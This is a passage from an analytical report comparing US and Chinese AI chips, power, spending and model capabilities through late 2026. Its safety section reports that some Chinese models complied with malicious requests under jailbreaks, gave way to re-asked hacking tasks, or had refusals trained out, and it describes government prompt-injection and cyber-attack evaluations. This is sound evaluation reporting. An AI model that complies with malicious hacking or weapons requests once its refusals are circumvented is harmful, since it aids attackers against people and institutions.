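| McGuire, median case | under 3% | 1% | – |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all memory Huawei can get | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory only | about 0.5% | – | about 1% |

The forecasts agree, but they could underestimate Huawei again. Epoch puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which matches McGuire's aggressive case and is twice his median forecast. Even so, Huawei is so far behind Nvidia that it would have to produce more than six times Epoch's median forecast to reach even a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output.

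Chinese production is also getting harder to check. American Affairs notes that China's commerce ministry put the publication TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities for reporting that a Taiwanese factory had made Huawei's designs through a third party. Accounts of Nvidia's sales in China also conflict, though these should be easy to establish. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the market had fallen to zero. Wilson's *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC of about a third in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of one family of chips there in the third quarter.

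Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies use. McGuire estimates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would add about 12% to Huawei's total, while the chips Google made for itself in 2025 would add 34% to Nvidia's. Including every producer therefore increases America's lead. But the gap in the compute each country can use is smaller, because Chinese companies still run American chips they bought earlier and rent others abroad. Anthropic cites a study which found that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened China's access. Today's ratio is presumably lower than that, and well below the 26 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei.

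### Memory and lithography

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026. An AI chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon called a logic die and keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies packed beside it. If the memory is slow, the logic die sits idle. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before an American ban took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

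China's own memory makers are only starting to make up the shortage of HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate, about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The other 750,000 are a version that Huawei designed around a slower, more plentiful type of memory. That version is well suited to processing a user's prompt but less suited to generating the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

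The second limit is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Dutch government won't let ASML sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and print each layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch expects SMIC to stay about that far behind until at least 2030.

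Defects make it expensive to compensate with bigger chips. Each square millimetre carries some chance of a flaw, so the share of working dies falls exponentially with size. In Epoch's example, if 70% of small phone chips (137 square millimetres) work, only 12% of dies six times as large will. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the logic dies for Huawei's 2025 chip would work, compared with about 35% of the smaller dies for its 2026 chip. This is probably why Huawei shrank them. McGuire notes that the newer chip has lower total processing performance than its predecessor. He suspects that TSMC made most or all of the earlier chip's dies, which Huawei obtained illicitly.

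Things improve for China in one respect between now and 2028 and get worse in another. Counting only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 the Chinese memory factories should have cut the first number to 11, but Nvidia's better chips raise the second to 9:

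11 × 9 ≈ 100

Even if China did very well at making memory, it could produce only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's total, and the smuggled memory would be worth over $40 billion.

Epoch also modelled a much more optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory industry grows well beyond most forecasts. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia should be making in 2028. The years after that are harder to predict. Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another to fit in more transistors without finer printing, but the first AI chip built this way is due in 2030. Wilson, in an article that openly sides with Beijing, relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. It produces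 the right light but has not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Foreign control of the best chipmaking equipment is close to complete, but Chinese firms have been buying older machines from the next tier down in bulk. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. These are the more advanced of its deep-ultraviolet lines.

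Bernstein Research expects Chinese chipmakers to supply 55% of the home market by 2027 and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028, according to Forkast. This forecast and McGuire's could both be right, because Bernstein measures output against what it expects Chinese customers to buy, and a country can meet its own demand with a small fraction of America's computing power. They do differ on demand, which McGuire expects to grow exponentially in China as models get bigger, so that the shortage gets worse every year. Bernstein's forecast is more useful if Chinese companies mostly want cheap, adequate models for factories and offices, and McGuire's is more useful if they want to train the largest model in the world.

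In November 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission supported McGuire's view in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which includes a chapter on China's bid to control the AI supply chain. According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, the commission concluded that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still lag those of Nvidia and AMD, and that China trails in top-end manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software. It called the gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". Congress created the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, so it was unlikely to understate them, but on this point it found China weaker than many American officials imply.

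### What the percentages miss

Comparing chips by their rated computing power exaggerates China's position in one way, because it leaves out software. Nvidia has spent many years developing CUDA, the software that keeps its chips busy, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

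That may be changing. DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 model on Huawei chips, according to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre. Epoch thinks that Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve its software, as American laboratories helped Nvidia, because they are short of chips and have a strong incentive to get more out of each one. The potential gains are large. On one Nvidia system, the same chips produced 1,920 fragments of text a second with one software package and 9,228 with another.

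In other ways the paper figures understate what Huawei can do. The chips it can build from Chinese HBM come to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 when measured by memory speed, nearly three times their share by arithmetic speed, and to 3.2% in 2028. Memory speed is often what matters for running a finished model. Huawei also builds larger systems, and its next one is supposed to link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Huawei's system cannot do this, so how much of the extra size is usable depends on the job. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to work that out.

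None of these adjustments comes near a factor of 25. They matter more for how well China can deploy AI than for whether it can outbuild America.

### Electricity

China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to official statistics, against about 4,300 in the United States. It also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, while America added about 50. Most of China's new capacity was solar, which produces full power for only part of the day, so the gap in usable electricity from new capacity is smaller than eight to one, though still very large. JPMorganChase says the energy gap is widening in China's favour and counts it among the main constraints on America's lead in hardware.

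America generates enough electricity for its AI chips, at least for now, but has trouble getting enough of it to one site soon enough. By a rough calculation, the 5.9 million chips in Epoch's estimate for Nvidia would need 8.3 gigawatts if each drew 1.4 kilowatts, roughly the rating of Nvidia's current flagship. Running nonstop for a year, they would use about 72 terawatt-hours, or 1.7% of American generation. Cooling and networking would add to this, but many of the chips will go to other countries.

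In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman called the wait to connect new power to the American grid "immense". He said China has more spare grid capacity than America, has more generation on the way, and is building nuclear plants faster. American developers have found ways around the wait. Edelman said the two Colossus data centres built by Elon Musk's xAI, for example, run largely on natural gas, which exposes nearby communities to emissions.

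Those communities are also a constraint. Edelman said the politics of AI had changed greatly in six months, and that for most Americans the issue is whether someone will build a data centre near them. Opponents object that the buildings are huge, create few jobs and may use a lot of water. Edelman advises watching how many projects get finished, because developers have announced far more than they are on course to complete. Permits and finance are both causes of the shortfall.

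China's power isn't clean either, since it depends heavily on coal. Chinese companies don't have enough chips, but if they did, they would have little trouble finding the electricity to run them.

### Can cheap power make up for scarce chips?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of buying and running an AI chip, so cheap power doesn't help much. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. Running nonstop at 1.4 kilowatts for four years, the chip uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours. If power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour in America and half that in China, the American electricity bill is about $3,900, bringing the total to $43,900. Running the chip in China instead would save just under $2,000, or 4.5% of that total.

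China mostly has to use its own chips, which changes the cost comparison. Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, has no authoritative price, but Epoch considers about $20,000 reasonable. Two of them match the memory speed of one Nvidia B300, so for work that depends on memory speed, the hardware costs the same, about $40,000. For work that depends on arithmetic speed, such as much of training, matching one B300 takes 6.75 Ascends, which cost about $135,000.

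They will probably need more energy too. Huawei's 384-chip system of 2025 does arithmetic faster than Nvidia's 72-chip rack but draws four times the power, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*. Since the Huawei system also does more work, assuming four times the energy for the same work is slightly pessimistic for the older chip. There is no good public figure for the new one. The table includes estimates for both two and four times the energy.

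| System | Chips | Power over four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B300, at 8 cents | $40,000 | $3,900 | $43,900 |
| Two 950DTs (equal memory speed), twice the energy, at 4 cents | $40,000 | $3,900 | $43,900 |
| Two 950DTs, four times the energy, at 4 cents | $40,000 | $7,800 | $47,800 |
| 6.75 950DTs (equal arithmetic), four times the energy, at 4 cents | $135,000 | $7,800 | $142,800 |

With electricity at half the US price, China pays the same as the United States for memory-bound work if its chips use twice as much energy, and 9% more if they use four times as much. That extra cost is tolerable, and it helps explain how Chinese companies might offer cheap AI services at home. For arithmetic-bound work, China pays more than three times as much as the United States, and even free electricity would barely narrow the gap.

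Huawei's price is the least certain input to the table. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Dividing that by Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips gives an average of $8,000 each, though most of those chips are cheaper models than the 950DT. If the 950DT did sell for $8,000, the last row of the table would fall to about $62,000. That is some 40% above the American total, but a government that wanted the computing power badly enough could pay it.

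Prices matter only when every input is for sale. Suppose an American company has the B300 but must wait a year for a grid connection, and will replace the chip on the same date regardless. The chip then works for three years instead of four, and its cost per working year rises from $10,000 to $13,300. To avoid the wait, the company could pay up to 35 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than four times the assumed price, and still break even. That is why developers put up with gas turbines. It also means that a power shortage mostly causes delays and higher fuel bills for America, as long as some power is available.

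If no electricity were available at any price, American chips would be unusable until the grid caught up, and China would gain on the United States in the meantime. But the shortage would have to leave ten of every eleven American chips idle to erase an 11-to-1 lead in computing power.

Even with unlimited free power, a Chinese company can't get more computing power than its chips allow. China's electricity would matter much more if the country could get large numbers of foreign chips, because it could put them to use quickly. Anyone worried about China's power stations therefore has more reason to care about who sells it chips.

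### Data centres

There are few public figures for either country's total AI capacity, so the best evidence is the size of the largest sites. At the end of 2025 the largest data centre in operation was Colossus in Memphis, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to McGuire. By September 2026 the largest was the neighbouring Colossus 2, which draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI (2026), *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

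Huawei has announced a cluster comparable to the first Colossus. 3DTested describes it as 524,288 Ascend 950DTs, projected for 2026 or 2027, with 524 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. That is about the same as 265,000 H100s or H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. On paper, the cluster could give China a site to match America's largest of late 2025. But Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in all of 2026. At that rate, the cluster would use well over a year's production and leave nothing for other customers.

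A country with few chips can still carry out one very large training run by pooling them. If Beijing told its companies to do this, China's gap with the United States at the frontier would be much narrower than its gap in total compute. Every other use of AI would suffer, including in the factories and hospitals where Chinese leaders most want it. American companies face a milder version of this choice, because they also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers.

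Chinese companies had almost no AI data-centre presence abroad when McGuire wrote. He found no evidence that any of them owned a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

### Money

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. Most of the increase is for AI, though some of the total is not. Kyle Chan told the Brookings podcast that estimates for 2027 come to $1 trillion or more across the United States.

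McGuire estimated that American cloud providers were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. If a ratio of seven applied to American providers' 2026 plans, China's cloud companies would spend about $100 billion that year.

The Chinese state makes up some of the difference by funding the country's chip industry. China has spent over $150 billion on its chip supply chain in the past decade, according to World Trade Scanner's *US Restrictions on China Inhibit Advanced Chip Production*. Oxman (2026), who heads an American technology lobby, cited in congressional testimony a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing up to $70 billion more in incentives. The decade's spending is about a fifth of what the four American companies planned for a single year.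 But it paid for factories and tools, which can produce chips for a long time, whereas the American companies spend much of their money on chips that will be out of date within about five years.

McGuire explains China's low spending mainly by the shortage of chips, so the American lead in spending shouldn't be counted as a second advantage on top of the lead in chips. Alibaba and Tencent, he says, aren't building enormous data centres because they couldn't fill them. Anthropic partly disagrees, saying Chinese laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to spend more. Chinese investment will jump whenever chip supply improves if McGuire is right, but if Anthropic is right, it will rise only as Chinese customers start paying more for AI.

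American companies are spending on AI ahead of the returns. JPMorganChase, which has commercial reasons to favour an investment boom, notes that the productivity gains needed to justify the spending have not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. Edelman observed that the money comes largely from pension funds and from the advertising and other profits of established technology companies. It could dry up if share prices fell sharply. China's state funds are less exposed to a crash, but they are no less likely to spend money badly.

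### Talent and data

The hawks and the sceptics mostly agree that China has strong AI talent. Anthropic calls China's AI researchers world-class, JPMorganChase writes of a "deep bench" of engineers, and McGuire says that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, algorithms, data, applications and electricity. These are judgments rather than measurements, and the concession is convenient for advocates of chip controls, because if China is strong in everything else, restricting chips is the only way left to hold it back. Still, it is hard to name a recent result in Chinese AI that contradicts these judgments. Skilled people also bring knowledge from earlier jobs, and the team that built the Shenzhen prototype includes former ASML engineers.

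Data may favour China more as AI moves into machines. Developers in both countries can train on much the same public text and code, so neither side has a large advantage there, but whoever runs factories, vehicles and robots collects the records of how they behave. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, argues that China's open-weight models reinforce its industrial strength. The models are cheap, so more people use and adapt them, which improves them and draws in more users. In March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that China is becoming the world's assembler of AI-equipped machines and could make other countries dependent on it, but only if they keep their markets open to its products. For a robot on an assembly line, factory data could well matter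 more than another hundred thousand chips, but it may do little for a model that writes software or does mathematics, and nobody has shown how much it improves a general-purpose model.

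## How far behind Chinese models are

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones in general ability, according to the most careful tests, and about four months behind in some kinds of hacking. Other estimates range from two to nine months. The claim in Premise 3 that China is "close" could mean any of these gaps.

### Points and months

The gap can be stated as a difference in test scores on a given date, or as the time since an American model first reached the score the best Chinese model has now. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to convert one into the other. It combines the results of dozens of tests into a single scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a fit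 starting in April 2024 gives about 15. So

months = 12 × difference in points ÷ points gained per year

If models improve by 14 to 15 points a year, a five-point gap is equivalent to 4 to 4.3 months. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is 14 to 30 points at that rate. A 30-point gap between the best American and Chinese models would be larger than the 24-point gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.

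Real scores don't rise smoothly, so the measured gap depends heavily on the date. In Epoch AI's table for 2025, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145.3 in late July, two points below xAI's Grok 4, which had been released two weeks earlier. A measurement that week would have put the gap at two or three months. By mid-December the best Chinese score was still 145.3, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. The formula converts that 8.7-point difference into a gap of about seven months. Counting from April, when OpenAI's o3 passed 145.3, gives eight months.

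The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's error range for Alibaba's best model runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which equals about 11 months of progress. Averages are more reliable. Epoch finds that American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 on, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic's target therefore starts near the widest gap of the period and goes well beyond it. Aschenbrenner wants a pause of perhaps six months for safety work, which would use up nearly all of an average lead.

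The gap in months can shrink without China catching up in ability, because the lag also depends on how fast models improve. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that speed a five-point gap takes ten months to close. If the speed of progress doubles and the lag falls from 14 months to seven, the difference in ability stays the same.

### What the main tests found

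Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This figure, one of the smallest in circulation, compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. People often read it as China's lag because the strongest open-weight models are now usually Chinese, but American companies publish weights too, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. If more Chinese companies do this, the open-weight gap will overstate China's lag.

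Epoch also puts the same gap at 8 points, which would take six or seven months to gain at the usual rate of progress. The gap in points can differ from the gap in months because a strong American release immediately widens the gap in points, while an open model may still match a model only a few months old.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

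UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier when it was released. UK AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and says its setup probably slightly understates what open models can do.

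The broadest government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading US models. It used nine tests in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, chosen before it saw the results.

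To combine them, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. Estimating difficulty lets it compare models that were tested on different sets of tasks. It scales the ability scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

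In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in general ability, and the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. The hacking result agrees with UK AISI's results on short tasks. The drop in the general-ability gap from eight months to six is harder to interpret, because CAISI's GLM-5.2 results leave out the abstract-reasoning test, which was one of V4 Pro's weak points.

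Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience building American companies' businesses in China, gives the lowest estimate. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, he says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months", but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that number.

The newest reports also conflict. In October, the state-owned China Daily reported the smallest gap on record, "around 3 percent" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A percentage gap is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Gemini 3 Pro and the best Chinese model of December 2025 were 6% apart on Epoch's scale, while V4 Pro was 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's, yet both gaps were seven or eight months. In late November, Ahmed wrote in Tom's Hardware that the lag could reach nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models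 may fall behind*, 2026). He also reported that Epoch puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August 2026 model, six to seven months behind.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
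| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | about 4 |
| Graylin, 2026 | Not stated | 2 to 3 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | up to 9 |

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows the American lead increasing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* counters that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. All three findings could be right, since they come from tests of different things.

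China's position doesn't depend on one company. In November 2025, CAISI named a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI as China's most capable. A DeepSeek model took its place in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the world's best open-weight model when it came out in June.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, which is close to Graylin's figure. CAISI's results on six tests show how the same model can look nearly equal or far behind:

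| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 46% | – |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% | 42% |
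| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39% |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models. The largest gaps are on the tests at the bottom of the table. One explanation is that developers trained their models on published questions or very similar material, which can raise scores on public tests more than on unpublished ones. This can't explain every gap, because the hacking challenges are public and have the widest gap. Chinese models may also be worse at long tasks with many steps, as the results from the simulated network suggest.

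American laboratories also train their models to do well on benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says this is the industry standard and that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It considers GLM-5.3's published scores genuine but expects the model to be narrower than its American rivals. If both sides inflate their scores, the measured gap is wrong only by the difference in how much they inflate them, which nobody has measured.

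The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, show how much the verdict can depend on the choice of comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It also became the first Chinese model to top a popular coding leaderboard run by Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

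A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 can therefore be first at one kind of programming and far behind at another. Arena's ranking matters to someone choosing a coding assistant, but the argument about military power depends more on the institutes' tests.

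Estimates also depend on which American models count. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners. CAISI's May chart compares publicly released models, but its July report includes Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement would increase China's lag at the end of 2025 from eight months to about a year, though the released model may have differed from the announced one. Unreleased models should count in a comparison of laboratories, but not in a comparison of what customers or hackers can use. The institutes also turned off some of the American models' filters before testing them, so the scores show what the models can do rather than what the public can make them do.

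Most comparisons leave out price. UK AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. Extra runs don't help if the model can't do the task at all, and V4-Pro's poor result suggests that this is often the case on long attacks. CAISI found a smaller price advantage when it compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4-Pro cost less on five of the seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

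### The hacking gap after GLM-5.3

UK AISI warned that its July result didn't show whether Chinese developers could repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai claimed something close to such a jump in August, when it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

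In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP said the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They rely on an unnamed American developer, which they say reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

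The company has a stake in what it reports, and government testers' results on earlier Chinese models were less alarming. Even if the report is accurate, a five-month gap falls within UK AISI's range of four to seven months. It would be new, though, for a Chinese laboratory to match an unusually large jump about as fast as it matches ordinary progress, and then publish the resulting model for anyone to download.

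### Distillation

American laboratories say Chinese ones have kept up partly by copying. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks", in which they train on American models' answers without permission, and also blames loopholes in the export controls. The House committees state as a finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

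According to the committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees also object to American data-labelling firms selling training data to Chinese developers, which does not involve copying. Part of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex, and the records that would show how many answers each Chinese company collected belong to its American competitors.

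Outsiders have to look for signs of distillation in the finished models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. This is plausible because American companies filter dangerous requests, so a company copying their models would collect few good examples of finished attacks. But training aimed at popular tests would produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

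Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories deny distilling American models. Graylin says nearly all laboratories distill one another's models, including within the United States, and that American companies can spot Chinese copying more easily because their models run on their own servers. Anyone can run Chinese open-weight models on other machines, so their makers can't see who is learning from them. He also doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

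Talented researchers can also copy, so the publication figures don't establish how much Chinese developers copied. The public evidence makes some distillation likely but doesn't show how much of their progress came from it. If American companies cut off access to their models, as they are now trying to do, a growing gap would suggest that distillation mattered. But Chinese developers are also short of chips, so a wider gap in 2027 could come from either the lost access or the shortage.

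The share of China's progress that comes from copying matters because a laboratory that depends on copying has trouble taking the lead. It has to wait for a stronger model to become available, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. That takes months, and by then the American laboratory usually has a newer model. If all of China's progress came from copying, premise 3 would be right that China is close, but America would have little reason to fear that copying alone could put China ahead. American laboratories could also widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

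Few people think Chinese progress is all copying. A developer can start with a model distilled from several American ones, then continue training it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. In those fields it may surpass the models it was distilled from. It can also help its developers with their research.

If GLM-5.3 really did match Mythos Preview at hacking, Z.ai probably developed a good part of that ability itself rather than through distillation. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying it on a large scale. It could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was public, but that model scored 41% on CAISI's exploit test with its filters off, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, and the public version had its filters on. The House committees' two claims are therefore in tension, because the smaller the remaining gap in hacking,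 the less copying from public models can explain how Z.ai narrowed it.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a Chinese developer copied anything to build its model. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That model was well behind the frontier.

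### Safety

Chinese models have generally been easier to misuse than American ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic cites this result and reports that an independent assessment in April 2026 found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 far less likely than American models to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

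Newer models partly repeat the pattern. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without saying anything malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions in an email or document could take control of the model while it worked for a user. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks that CAISI developed for the test longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models.

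Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from building exploits or attacking the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

These comparisons are partly between open and closed models. An American company can screen requests with separate filters and ban abusive customers. CAISI left the American models' filters on for its safety tests, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the published weights on its own computers, so the tests did not include any extra protection in Z.ai's online service. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals out of a model, and the House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness, and a Chinese company that kept its best model closed could use the same filters as OpenAI or Anthropic.

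## What export controls have done

Premise 4 is that the United States and its partners control inputs that can preserve the American lead. The US government has acted on this premise since October 2022, and its export controls are the closest thing to a test of it. The test is a poor one because officials kept changing the rules and nobody can observe how China would have fared without the controls.

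Officials also broadened the aims of the controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, described the rules of 2022 and 2023 as limiting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. These two aims can conflict, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei.

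### Four years of changing rules

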